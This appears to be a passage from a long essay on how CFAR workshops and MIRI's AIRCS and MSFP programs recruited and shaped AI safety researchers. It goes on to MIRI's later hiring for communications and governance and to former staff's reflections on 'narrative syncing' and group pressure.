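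Many people found MIRI by reading Yudkowsky's essays long before any workshop, which fits his high position. On a measure based on the few largest influences on each respondent, direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit given to named influences, compared with 15% for books and other writing. Workshops provided plenty of such contact, so CFAR's own score may understate its influence.

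Its score also doesn't measure how well AIRCS or MSFP did. When respondents named either program as a top influence, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to MIRI and half to CFAR. This avoided counting the same influence twice but mixed the programs' effects with everything else the two organizations did. Most of the influences respondents described probably dated from 2015 to 2018, and AIRCS began only in 2018.

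Survey respondents were negative about organizations and writing associated with the rationality community more often than about the others, with some exceptions. This is striking because the respondents were mostly success stories. Rose pointed out that anyone these groups had driven out of the field would not have been invited.

Open Philanthropy surveyed people only once, so it could not compare their beliefs about AI before and after a program. It asked what had made them more useful, and a person can find a workshop useful without agreeing with the people who ran it.

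### What donors paid for

Most donors judged CFAR by the people it brought into AI work. When Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant, it praised the 2015 MSFP for recruiting MIRI staff. It gave another $1 million in January 2018 and a final "exit grant" of $375,000 in February 2020, enough for about a year.

Salamon made a similar case to donors. In a discussion of CFAR's work in 2017, she said that the good CFAR did grew almost in proportion to the number of free programs it could run, because it could aim these at important AI work.

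A 2019 comparison of AI charities praised AIRCS as an "on-ramp for technically talented researchers." The reviewer considered the scarcity of such researchers one of the field's main bottlenecks. Given this praise, a reader asked why the comparison hadn't reviewed CFAR separately. In a related discussion, a donor wrote that nearly all of CFAR's activity was motivated by its effects on people likely to influence AI, and that they did not distinguish much between types of workshop. The donor did not expect CFAR to admit only people who were very likely to work on AI, since it probably couldn't predict who would.

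That is a donor's view of CFAR's motives, and Leah Libresco, who had taught there for other reasons, would have disagreed about her own classes. But it shows that at least one supporter was willing to fund general workshops as a way to affect AI. In 2019, CFAR told donors that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should also lower their estimate of CFAR.

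For donors who valued that research, a new researcher was worth about the same whether they arrived already convinced about AI risk or changed their mind at Bodega Bay. This may be partly why CFAR put so much effort into counting careers and never published a survey of what participants believed about AI when they arrived.

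## 2020 to 2026: MIRI stops recruiting through workshops

At the end of 2019, MIRI expected to keep recruiting through workshops. It told donors that workshops were the best way it knew to put talented people on a path to becoming useful AI researchers and engineers (MIRI 2019). It had run eight in 2019, planned ten for 2020, and was considering a shorter version of MSFP. Its research staff had grown by eight in two years and would reach 20 in February 2020, when a ninth recruit was due to start. It expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

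Instead, AIRCS stopped within a few months. MIRI dates the last workshops to late 2019 and early 2020, just before the pandemic.

### Why the workshops did not resume

In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, and the pandemic made it unsafe for strangers to share a house during workshops. AIRCS had still not restarted by October 2021, months after vaccines became available. Salamon wrote on LessWrong that the main reason was not the pandemic but that MIRI had sponsored the workshops to staff particular research programs, which it had since discontinued.

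MIRI's own account mostly supports her. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent that he had described in 2018, had "largely failed." He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not know whether he and his colleagues had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon he expected AI as capable as people in every area.

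MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the change more mildly than Salamon did, calling it "scaling back." Some staff were still trying to rescue the research at that point. Their efforts may have failed over the following ten months, or Salamon may have simplified what happened. The strategy update doesn't mention AIRCS, so Salamon is the only source for the link between the research and the workshops. She was in a good position to know, and her explanation fits the dates.

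A shortage of money was not the cause. By late December, donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year, and it saw no need for a winter fundraiser.

The pandemic may also have hastened the end of the research. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small quarantine groups. They found that they tested ideas faster and changed direction more often. MIRI said the biggest of these changes was the move away from the 2017 research. MIRI had noticed that research retreats produced unusually good conversations and hoped to make its workplace permanently more like one. Living this way probably also left researchers with fewer outsiders to question their housemates' conclusions.

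Salamon still wanted to run workshops like AIRCS if another group would pay for them or lend researchers, though she expected them to be less tied to MIRI. According to a notice on MIRI's page for the series, as of 2023 MIRI was not actively planning any AIRCS workshops but might run more events. By 2024, MIRI had also closed MIRIx, a smaller program in which it reimbursed volunteers around the world for organizing their own workshops. One purpose of MIRIx was to find researchers MIRI would like to hire.

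### Who left

MIRI did not name the people who left in 2020. It said only that some of the staff on the 2017 research were departing because MIRI was moving away from work "they were particularly suited for." Other staff were trying to save the research or had moved on to different experiments. So at least some people left because their skills no longer fit, whether or not they agreed with MIRI about the danger of AI. MIRI had looked for engineers with an unusual taste for abstraction, which was less useful once the project had failed.

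MIRI was no more hopeful than before about other groups' approaches, and it expected its next research to differ from what was popular elsewhere. People who had accepted its account of the technical problem therefore had no solution to turn to. MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, which MIRI attributes to scaling back.

The next large departure came after MIRI changed its focus. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, the first since July 2022, MIRI said that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

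Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of agents, would leave at the end of June. The team included Scott Garrabrant, one of MSFP's best-known recruits. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored it, no longer expected significant results soon enough. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial services.

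MIRI called this parting ways, but Abram Demski, a member of the team since 2017, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on looking for grants and jobs.

In Schneider's account of how workplaces become like-minded, people who fit badly tend to leave. The Agent Foundations researchers had once fitted MIRI very well, but MIRI changed. They planned to continue the same work independently, so they presumably thought it more promising than Soares and Yudkowsky did, but their departure is not evidence that they were less worried about AI. It would have left MIRI's staff more united behind the new strategy even if nobody changed their mind.

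Soares stayed and is now MIRI's president. MIRI also continued to support a small amount of technical research.

### A researcher who kept quiet about his disagreements

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, after the workshops had ended. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is one of the more candid accounts of how views spread inside MIRI. Kwa was on a small team of junior researchers whom Soares loosely mentored, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Kwa had joined because he was impressed by a teammate, Vivek Hebbar, and hoped Hebbar's work with Soares would produce something exceptional.

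He said that the whole point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. But Soares kept most of his specific ideas from the team because he feared they might help people build more powerful AI. Kwa's team was supposed to learn his outlook and then find results without those ideas. Researchers needed Soares's approval before telling outsiders anything he had told them. Since it was hard to tell which of their own ideas came from his, they had a strong reason to share nothing. When they did talk to Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier had he heard them sooner.

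According to Kwa, Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, and this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him." Kwa disagreed with many parts of Soares's worldview. He thought he could probably be persuaded on about a third of these points, but was afraid to raise them all because he expected that Soares would despair and give up talking to him.

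If Kwa is right, the staff agreed less than they appeared to. An observer at those meetings could have thought that silent staff were persuaded, much as AIRCS staff could have misread Arthur when he withheld his best criticism. Kwa was frustrated when he described this, and Soares gave his own perspective in the discussion. But Kwa also said that he felt little resentment, had learned to think more concretely, and that the team would have done worse without Soares.

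Kwa went part-time in March 2023 because the project had produced too few concrete problems to work on, and he later looked for work with quicker feedback. His teammate Peter Barnett stayed and moved to MIRI's governance team. A survey of MIRI's current staff would include Barnett but miss Kwa's disagreements.

### Jobs in communications and governance

MIRI now hires mainly for two teams. The communications team tries to alert the public to the danger of superintelligence, and the governance team works out how governments could halt its development. In 2024, MIRI was already looking for more communications specialists and governance researchers for the following year (MIRI 2024). In late 2025, the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

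That December, after Soares and Yudkowsky's book had become a bestseller, MIRI announced that it hoped to hire between two and eight more communications staff within three months. It listed seven overlapping roles:

- core communications manager
- social media manager
- media outreach director
- analyst, to test which explanations work
- "pipeline builder," to find reliable ways of reaching new audiences
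- staff writer
- managing editor

MIRI wanted to hear first from people in its existing network and their friends, and planned a wider search on LinkedIn from January. Applicants would fill in a form. MIRI would then pay the promising ones $150 to do a trial task, and interview those who did it well. A trial task shows whether somebody can write or edit, but it gives much less opportunity than a workshop to befriend applicants or change their minds.

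A lack of money limited these plans at first. MIRI raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought that winter. Then Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its reserves roughly tripled, and it could hire with much more confidence.

By June 2026 MIRI was advertising for governance staff as well. The *Technical Governance Researcher* posting lists a salary of $120,000 to $200,000 a year for research, writing and briefing policymakers. MIRI wants applicants with a strong background in AI safety but doesn't require a formal degree. The *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* posting is for a more senior job that includes running future hiring rounds and fellowships. In the workshop years, Shlegeris did most of the technical interviews for engineers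 himself, on top of AIRCS admissions and his own research, as he explained in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*.

### A fellowship as a way in

MIRI has one program that resembles the old summer fellowship. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for eight weeks of full-time work in 2026 at $1,200 a week. Fellows would meet in Berkeley for the first week and could work from home after that. They would choose a project from the team's list or design one related to its agenda, then spend seven weeks on it under the team's guidance. Brewer and Barnett stated openly that one of the main goals was to find full-time staff, which the AIRCS web page had not done.

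Fellows could study, for example, how to detect AI training on monitored chips or how past arms treaties had built trust between hostile countries. Many of the suggested projects are based on the assumption that an international halt is worth preparing for. A fellow could discover that one way of enforcing a halt would fail, but would have fewer opportunities to ask whether a halt is a good idea. MSFP fellows, by contrast, had spent part of their time on rival views of the technical problem.

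The application took 45 to 60 minutes. Under MIRI's announcement on LessWrong, a reader suggested shortening the first stage so that busy people would not waste time, and was told that the team often relied on written answers even for an initial screening. Such answers can show how a person thinks, which MIRI also wanted to learn from the MSFP form. But they favor applicants who already know what the team hopes to read.

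Early-career researchers can also reach MIRI through programs that other organizations run. MIRI's *Careers* encourages them to apply to five of these, where its governance staff often mentor participants. The best known is MATS, in which newcomers do alignment research under an experienced mentor. MIRI's *Team* gives biographies of three governance researchers and the governance team's former leader, Lisa Thiergart, all of whom had taken part in MATS. One of the researchers, David Abecassis, a former video game designer, studied competition between the United States and China at MATS under Thiergart.

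Another program, ERA, is still supplying people to MIRI. Its *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) describes an Oxford mathematics student who has worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and will go on to study verification at MIRI.

These routes let MIRI judge months of someone's work instead of four days of conversation, and much of the persuasion now happens elsewhere. A person who has completed MATS has usually decided that AI is dangerous enough to work on, and has met researchers with different ideas about what to do. MIRI can then choose people who lean toward its own ideas. In 2014, by contrast, MIRI told mathematicians who wanted a research job to apply to one of its workshops first.

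### What MIRI asks about applicants' views

| Route | What MIRI asked for |
|---|---|
| MSFP, 2019 | Serious interest in technical progress on alignment |
| AIRCS, 2018 to 2020 | Enthusiasm for thinking about AI risk |
| Communications jobs, from December 2025 | No stated requirement to agree |
| Governance fellowship, 2026 | Deep concern about existential risk |
| Governance researcher and manager, 2026 | Broad agreement with MIRI's values and willingness to work toward its goals |

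MIRI now openly asks for agreement from applicants for governance jobs. It also states its goal in the advertisements for the researcher and the manager: "the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI," meaning the ability to halt dangerous AI development. Researchers must also be "passionate about MIRI's mission," the phrase it used when recruiting programmers in 2017. But the mission then was to work out how to build advanced AI safely, and a programmer could share it without having a view on whether governments should stop AI companies.

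In August 2026 MIRI was advertising a policy job in Washington that did not require much previous involvement in AI safety. Applicants did need to know MIRI's worldview, as the book presents it, well enough to decide whether they wanted to "push hard for the team." The book therefore serves some of the same purpose as the essays that early camp participants read in advance. It may persuade readers who have never met anyone from MIRI, and those who aren't persuaded can decide not to apply.

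The communications advertisement contains no such condition, but the job is to present "the MIRI worldview" to as many people as possible. Few people who think that worldview is wrong would want the job, so MIRI has little need for the condition.

It is reasonable for MIRI to be stricter about applicants' views now, because someone who briefs a government office on its behalf has to argue for its position. In 2019, a sceptical engineer could still have written good code, and a sceptical mathematician might have found a mistake that believers had missed. The condition also doesn't require applicants to share MIRI's whole worldview. Soares and Yudkowsky consider disaster the default outcome, but a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still sincerely want an off switch. MIRI still asks for people who will point out flaws in their own and others' thinking.

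Even so, MIRI has less room for disagreement about its overall direction than it did. In 2019 MIRI said its mathematical researchers followed their own models and taste, "without the expectation that everyone will share the same view of the problem." In 2026 it sought a governance manager who would review the team's work before publication, partly to make sure it was "consistent with broader MIRI goals".

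MIRI invited Arthur to a workshop despite his doubts. Someone with the same doubts who read the 2026 governance advertisements would probably not apply, and MIRI would have no chance to find out whether that person could be persuaded.

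## 2022 to 2026: organizers and former staff look back

MIRI now tells governance applicants which views it wants them to share. The old CFAR workshops encouraged agreement less directly, and Anna Salamon has spent much of the time since 2020 trying to explain what was wrong with how they did it. She had something of an existential crisis that year, and CFAR held no mainline workshops until autumn 2022.

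### Narrative syncing

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon contrasts sentences that share information with sentences meant to get people to conform. Someone who says "It will probably rain tomorrow" is sharing a prediction, and saying it has no effect on the weather. Someone who says "We don't shout around here" seems to be describing a custom, but their main purpose is to get the hearer to keep their voice down, and the sentence becomes true if enough people go along with it. An outsider who said that people in that office seem to avoid shouting would be describing the same custom without asking anyone to follow it.

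Salamon calls talk that enlists people "narrative syncing," and she doesn't object to most of it. Children use it to agree that the sand is lava in a game, and a university department uses it to settle on a time for its colloquium. It does harm when people mistake it for information. Some may change their beliefs in response to a social move, and others may keep their doubts to themselves because disagreeing looks like breaking a rule.

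One test, from a comment on *narrative syncing*, is whether people feel pressure not to disagree with a statement. "Advanced AI may be only ten years away" is a forecast if a guest can reply that fifty years sounds more likely and be given reasons in return, but it is narrative syncing if the guest senses that this reply would make them less welcome. Guests could find out which it was only by disagreeing, and those who hoped for a job at MIRI had good reason not to.

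Salamon's main example comes from AIRCS. "Alec," a composite of several participants, asks her what career to choose if he wants to help with AI risk. In one version she answers as truthfully as she can, saying that she isn't sure, that her own picture is confused, that MIRI and Paul Christiano are both hiring, and that no career she knows of is guaranteed to help. Alec seems angry and asks why he signed up for the program. In another version she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organizations. He is satisfied, but afterward she feels "vaguely dirty."

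She later came to think that Alec wanted to know which careers would make MIRI and the people around it treat him as one of them. In her truthful answer, she refused to tell him this but didn't admit she was refusing. In her simple answer, she told him, which made her partly responsible for his choice. She now thinks she should have said openly that the group tries not to have an approved answer and wants people to work out their own view. She could then have offered her opinions as her own, warned him that others disagreed, and helped him look for funding. She points out that this reply would also be narrative syncing, since she would be asking Alec to adopt a custom, but she wouldn't be presenting it as information about AI.

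Alec may simply have been annoyed that he had flown to California to ask an expert for advice and the expert had none, whether or not he wanted to belong to a group. One reader of the essay accepted the idea of narrative syncing but thought Salamon had applied it to a mostly unrelated problem. Salamon was also judging Alec's wishes largely from his expression and manner. But she says that elsewhere at AIRCS she did help decide who was inside the community and which ideas counted as legitimate, so whatever Alec wanted, guests had reason to hear her career advice as a condition of membership.

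If she is right about some of these guests, a few may have gone into AI safety because they wanted to be accepted, and picked up the usual opinions along the way. CFAR would have recorded them as successes when it counted alumni careers.

### Recruiting in an emergency

When CFAR announced in September 2025 that it would resume workshops, Salamon explained in a footnote what had troubled her in 2020. She had come to think that certain ways of getting large numbers of people to "sync up" were useless, and that there had been too much of this in her work with CFAR "and with recruitment for MIRI." She compared the method to the Democratic Party's. She also said that fear and urgency had made the problem worse, and that she was not satisfied with either of her essays trying to explain it.

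She writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she was scared about AI risk all the time and felt she was "in an emergency." She tried to put this aside at workshops and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI. Guests who had practical skills or ways of doing research that CFAR lacked could have broadened her outlook, but she was too tired to notice or care. Other staff and community leaders helped spread her narrow idea of which guests were worth attention, and alumni came to judge one another in much the same way. She contrasts the alumni with people who read and discussed the blog *Overcoming Bias* between 2007 and 2011, who she thinks engaged broadly and deeply without becoming a school of thought.

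Many guests also came wanting CFAR to make them more rational so that they could be better effective altruists, and some staff wanted them there for the same reason. Salamon thinks CFAR encouraged this and claimed more authority about how to think than it had earned. According to CFAR's list of problems with its workshops, the old ones had an agitated energy, and part of their message was "do X and you can maybe help with whether we'll all die."

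Between 2014 and 2020, Salamon would "freak out" when a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she expected many of the staff to lose heart if even a few people said they were doing it wrong. She felt she had to change CFAR's plans, refute the critic, or make such criticism less likely next time, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. In December 2016 she had promised to give students, though not the public, all the information they would want. The habit she describes would have made that promise hard to keep.

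The fear probably affected people who worked on AI risk more than it affected ordinary guests. Salamon says she harmed some people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. They were often desperate to be useful to AI safety and felt that their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept working at CFAR, MIRI or somewhere similar. Most were not mainline participants. She adds that this fear might have caused them trouble even without her. Somebody who felt that way would have found it very hard to conclude that MIRI was wrong, because they would have lost both their job and their reason for living as they did.

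Fear does not mean that Salamon or her colleagues were wrong about AI, since it is a reasonable response to real danger. Her account also draws a good deal on what she read and thought about after 2020, including economist Friedrich Hayek's work on how knowledge spreads through an economy, so she may now see pressure in conversations that she and her guests experienced at the time as ordinary explanation.

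### Benson-Tilsen and Sabien

Two people who knew the old CFAR well criticized it in the comments under the 2025 announcement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen attended MSFP in 2015 and later worked at MIRI, so he was one of the recruits CFAR had presented to donors as a success. He wrote that CFAR's programs had often been very helpful to many people, including him, but had also "not infrequently" damaged people's judgment for reasons to do with the group. He said that CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done nearly enough to treat newcomers as people who could help shape the group's story. He thought this distorted their thinking in many ways and linked it to the dangers of deferring to others.

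Suppose a new guest thinks the group has asked the wrong question about AI. If newcomers are authors, the objection may change what the group works on. If they are only an audience, an instructor will explain, perhaps kindly, why the group asks its question, and the guest will learn to ask it too. This can happen without anyone lying. Benson-Tilsen also thought that CFAR had tried several fixes without reaching the underlying problem, which he found hard to describe accurately.

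Duncan Sabien worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, was its curriculum director for much of that time, and wrote its handbook. He accused certain staff of having unstated agendas, of which AI was only one, that sometimes came before participants' interests. Several of the people he had in mind were still on the staff in 2025. In June 2022, he had emailed at least one of these staff members to say they should not take part in a revival, and had received no reply. He would strongly discourage friends and relatives from attending.

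Sabien thought these failings mattered because workshops make people vulnerable. Guests spend days at an isolated house reconsidering their problems, goals and values, with instructors who plainly have higher status. He thought only a few participants had been affected, but that people would feel differently about going if they knew staff might try to make use of them.

Salamon denied this. She said she had felt a duty of care throughout and had generally told participants when a recruiting aim affected how she dealt with them. She wrote that her mistake concerned narrative syncing and how she had set up the community, not dishonesty toward individuals. When a reader objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't, she agreed that disclosure does not make anyone neutral. She also conceded that people are unreliable judges of their own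 intentions.

### Hidden aims and distorted judgment

Sabien's accusation was mainly about hidden aims, and Benson-Tilsen's was about distorted judgment. A program can have either problem without the other. An instructor might consider a participant for a job at MIRI without telling them, and still argue with them fairly about AI. Another might announce that the workshop exists to find researchers, but run it so that nobody feels able to disagree.

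The public evidence on hidden aims is mostly one person's word against another's. Sabien says he saw the behavior himself, but he felt unable to give details. A reader warned him that without them, CFAR would face years of suspicion it could not answer. Salamon's "generally" allows for exceptions, and the former AIRCS staff member who supported her was vouching mainly for a program whose recruiting purpose MIRI had announced. An account from one guest who later learned that an instructor had been steering them toward MIRI would be more useful to outsiders than further assurances. The known facts about scouting, which most mainline guests had little reason to suspect, show that CFAR was not fully open, but not that anyone put recruiting ahead of a guest's welfare.

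The evidence for distorted judgment is better. Benson-Tilsen and Salamon disagree about whether CFAR can fix the problem, but both say it existed, and the admission reflects badly on Salamon. Arthur's experience at AIRCS fits their description, since he withheld his best criticism while MIRI was deciding whether to hire him. Nobody has measured how often judgment was distorted, or how many guests would have reached a different view of AI in a freer discussion. Benson-Tilsen and Salamon also worked in the same circle and had discussed such matters, so they are not fully independent witnesses.

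Hidden aims would mostly have affected which guests got attention and invitations, and so whom MIRI selected. Distorting people's judgment is a way of instilling views in them, and it could have affected even AIRCS guests who knew exactly why MIRI was paying for their flights.

### People who were glad they went

Many former staff and guests think well of the workshops. Salamon named two former instructors, Renshin (also known as Lauren Lee) and Adam Scholl, among those who publicly welcomed CFAR's return. One former participant who had also been a volunteer mentor and a full-time employee wrote that CFAR had given them confidence in solving their own problems, and that they had learned to value their voice and become "more openly disagreeable." Benson-Tilsen's criticism would lead one to expect the opposite, though a person can learn to contradict colleagues about how to run a workshop and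 still share their view of AI.

Leah Libresco, who had taught at CFAR for reasons unrelated to AI, also welcomed the new workshops. She described the attitude they were meant to replace as putting thoughtful, driven people into a workshop and getting out potential researchers who were convinced of existential risk. She herself had hoped guests would gain an inner freedom to think and act. When she asked how well her description of the old teaching fitted the new CFAR, Salamon rated the fit at about five out of ten.

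Salamon reports that a large portion of past participants said they were quite glad they had come, including months and years later. They credited the workshops with friendships, businesses and better habits. Total attendance was nearly 2,000, counting some people more than once, and she didn't say how many had told her they were glad. Such reports are good evidence that most participants were not badly treated, but poor evidence about whether the workshops distorted their judgment, because someone who had absorbed the group's opinions without noticing would probably be glad too.

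Sabien made a related point about the agreement score on his comment, which stood at minus two after 18 people had voted. He thought this was the result to expect if CFAR consistently harmed a small minority, since the many who had been well cared for would see no reason to believe him. But people can vote on LessWrong without any experience of CFAR, and readers taking sides could have produced the same score.

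Salamon gave a count for only one harm, mental illness. Of the about 1,800 people who had attended a workshop, she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or soon after one. The second episode seemed to follow the use of cannabis from another guest. A third person had an episode after being accepted but before attending. These numbers are far too small to show whether workshops raise the risk, but CFAR now advises people with a history of such episodes not to attend.

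Salamon thought the workshops had been good for people overall, especially those who "passed through briefly, and retained independent cultural influences." The people MIRI hired tended to do neither. Some attended several workshops, and most then moved to Berkeley to work among people who held the prevailing worldview there. So even if nearly all participants in the mainline workshops benefited, that is weak evidence of how the recruits fared.

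A workshop could also lead someone into work MIRI would have opposed. One commenter wrote that they had enjoyed CFAR ten years earlier, and that it had finally got them to study how to make AI more capable. They regretted this and did not know whether they had undone the damage.

### The workshops since November 2025

CFAR returned gradually. In the autumn of 2022 it ran four workshops in the Czech Republic. They were free, partly because CFAR wanted to work with its guests as collaborators rather than treat a workshop as a product. *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025) describes the next step, a short program at a summer camp where several instructors taught old and new classes. CFAR told campers it would try not to trample on people with its "rationality practices."

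The first full pilot ran in California from November 5 to 9, 2025, and CFAR (2025) published a series of posts in late December about what it had changed. The format has not changed, with about eight hours of classes a day and almost everyone staying in one house.

| | Until 2020 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests | About 25, later 40 | About 25 |
| Price | $3,900 | $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income |
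| Instructors | Mostly full-time | All very part-time |
| Classes | CFAR's original techniques | About two-thirds original, one-third new |
| Donors | Mostly people worried about AI | CFAR hopes for people who value its work for its own sake |

Several of the changes are meant to stop staff from steering people. Salamon now tries not to go to great lengths to change a guest unless she is equally willing to let the guest change her. Instructors encourage people to try a technique only if it makes sense to them, and to keep it only if they like the results. They present themselves as fellow hobbyists who have spent longer testing the exercises. Part-time staff have other sources of income and meaning, so they should find it easier to admit a workshop isn't working, or to close CFAR.

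CFAR says its new classes deal with what Salamon calls "who-ness," a deliberately loose word for a person's pride, spark and sense of being the author of their own life. In one class, guests noticed the quick questions they were using to judge one another, scored each other on them, and then talked to find out how accurate their scores were. The same lesson could have helped staff who scouted for researchers at the old workshops. CFAR no longer teaches Internal Double Crux, an exercise in which a person stages a debate between conflicting parts of themselves. Salamon thinks it often harms a person's sense of being whole, and CFAR had already dropped it from mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 pause.

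On the last day of the November workshop, guests spent three and a half hours on an activity called Questing. They took turns of about ten minutes as a "hero," who worked on whatever they liked, and a "sidekick," who helped as the hero directed. Questing scored higher than any other activity in the exit survey. Salamon says similar exercises left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked, but that the problem of staff exerting power over guests now appears to be solved.

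Jack Carroll, an instructor, told her that he liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. When a reader found this sad, Carroll said he had exaggerated. He had always liked the participants in many ways, but he used to feel that he represented CFAR and had to seem skilled, and he hid between classes as much as he could. In November he felt he was not trying to sell anything. He added that this was partly because he had become less shy. His account is more convincing than the exit survey because he explains what had changed for him and gives a reason unrelated to CFAR. Still, both come from people who had either designed the changes or just enjoyed them as participants.

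### Whether AI recruiting plays a part

Salamon says the new CFAR does not aim to recruit people into AI safety or persuade anyone about AI policy. Her reasons for running it "do and don't relate to AI safety," and she hopes, but does not promise, that guests who learn to trust their own judgment will be less inclined to help AI companies. Many guests will come from the rationality community, where worry about AI is common. They may well discuss it at dinner, but the instructors no longer have a MIRI research program to recruit for.

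CFAR also no longer asks for money on the grounds that its work will help with AI risk. Salamon said she would close CFAR rather than raise money that way again. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and in December CFAR had enough money for roughly four months. It planned four mainline workshops for 2026, beginning near Austin in January, and expected to lose money on them as well. CFAR was still advertising workshops in the autumn of 2026.

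Some readers doubted that new intentions would be enough. One, who had attended a 2018 workshop run by MIRI and CFAR, thought teachers would find it hard not to treat students as people to be fixed when everyone meets for only a few days. Another saw a tension between teaching techniques that CFAR believes in and inviting guests to explore as equals, and suggested telling guests plainly which parts were teaching and which were shared exploration.

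When a third reader asked why CFAR had kept the old format, Salamon replied that the workshops served more to create a certain kind of social setting than to train individuals. She thinks people reason partly through the company they keep, and that strangers need about two days to start talking freely. CFAR is therefore relying on the same social influence that Benson-Tilsen blamed for distorting people's judgment, and hopes that a less frightened and more varied group will use it better.

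CFAR still lists several open problems. One is that guests who practice deferring to instructors about "what weird things to do with their minds" may later be easier for a cult to recruit. Another is that neither staff nor alumni can explain well how a workshop changes people, or whether the rationality exercises are the main cause. Salamon wants a way to check whether workshops also cause unwanted changes in guests' psychology or culture, but wrote in December 2025 that CFAR did not yet know how to do this.
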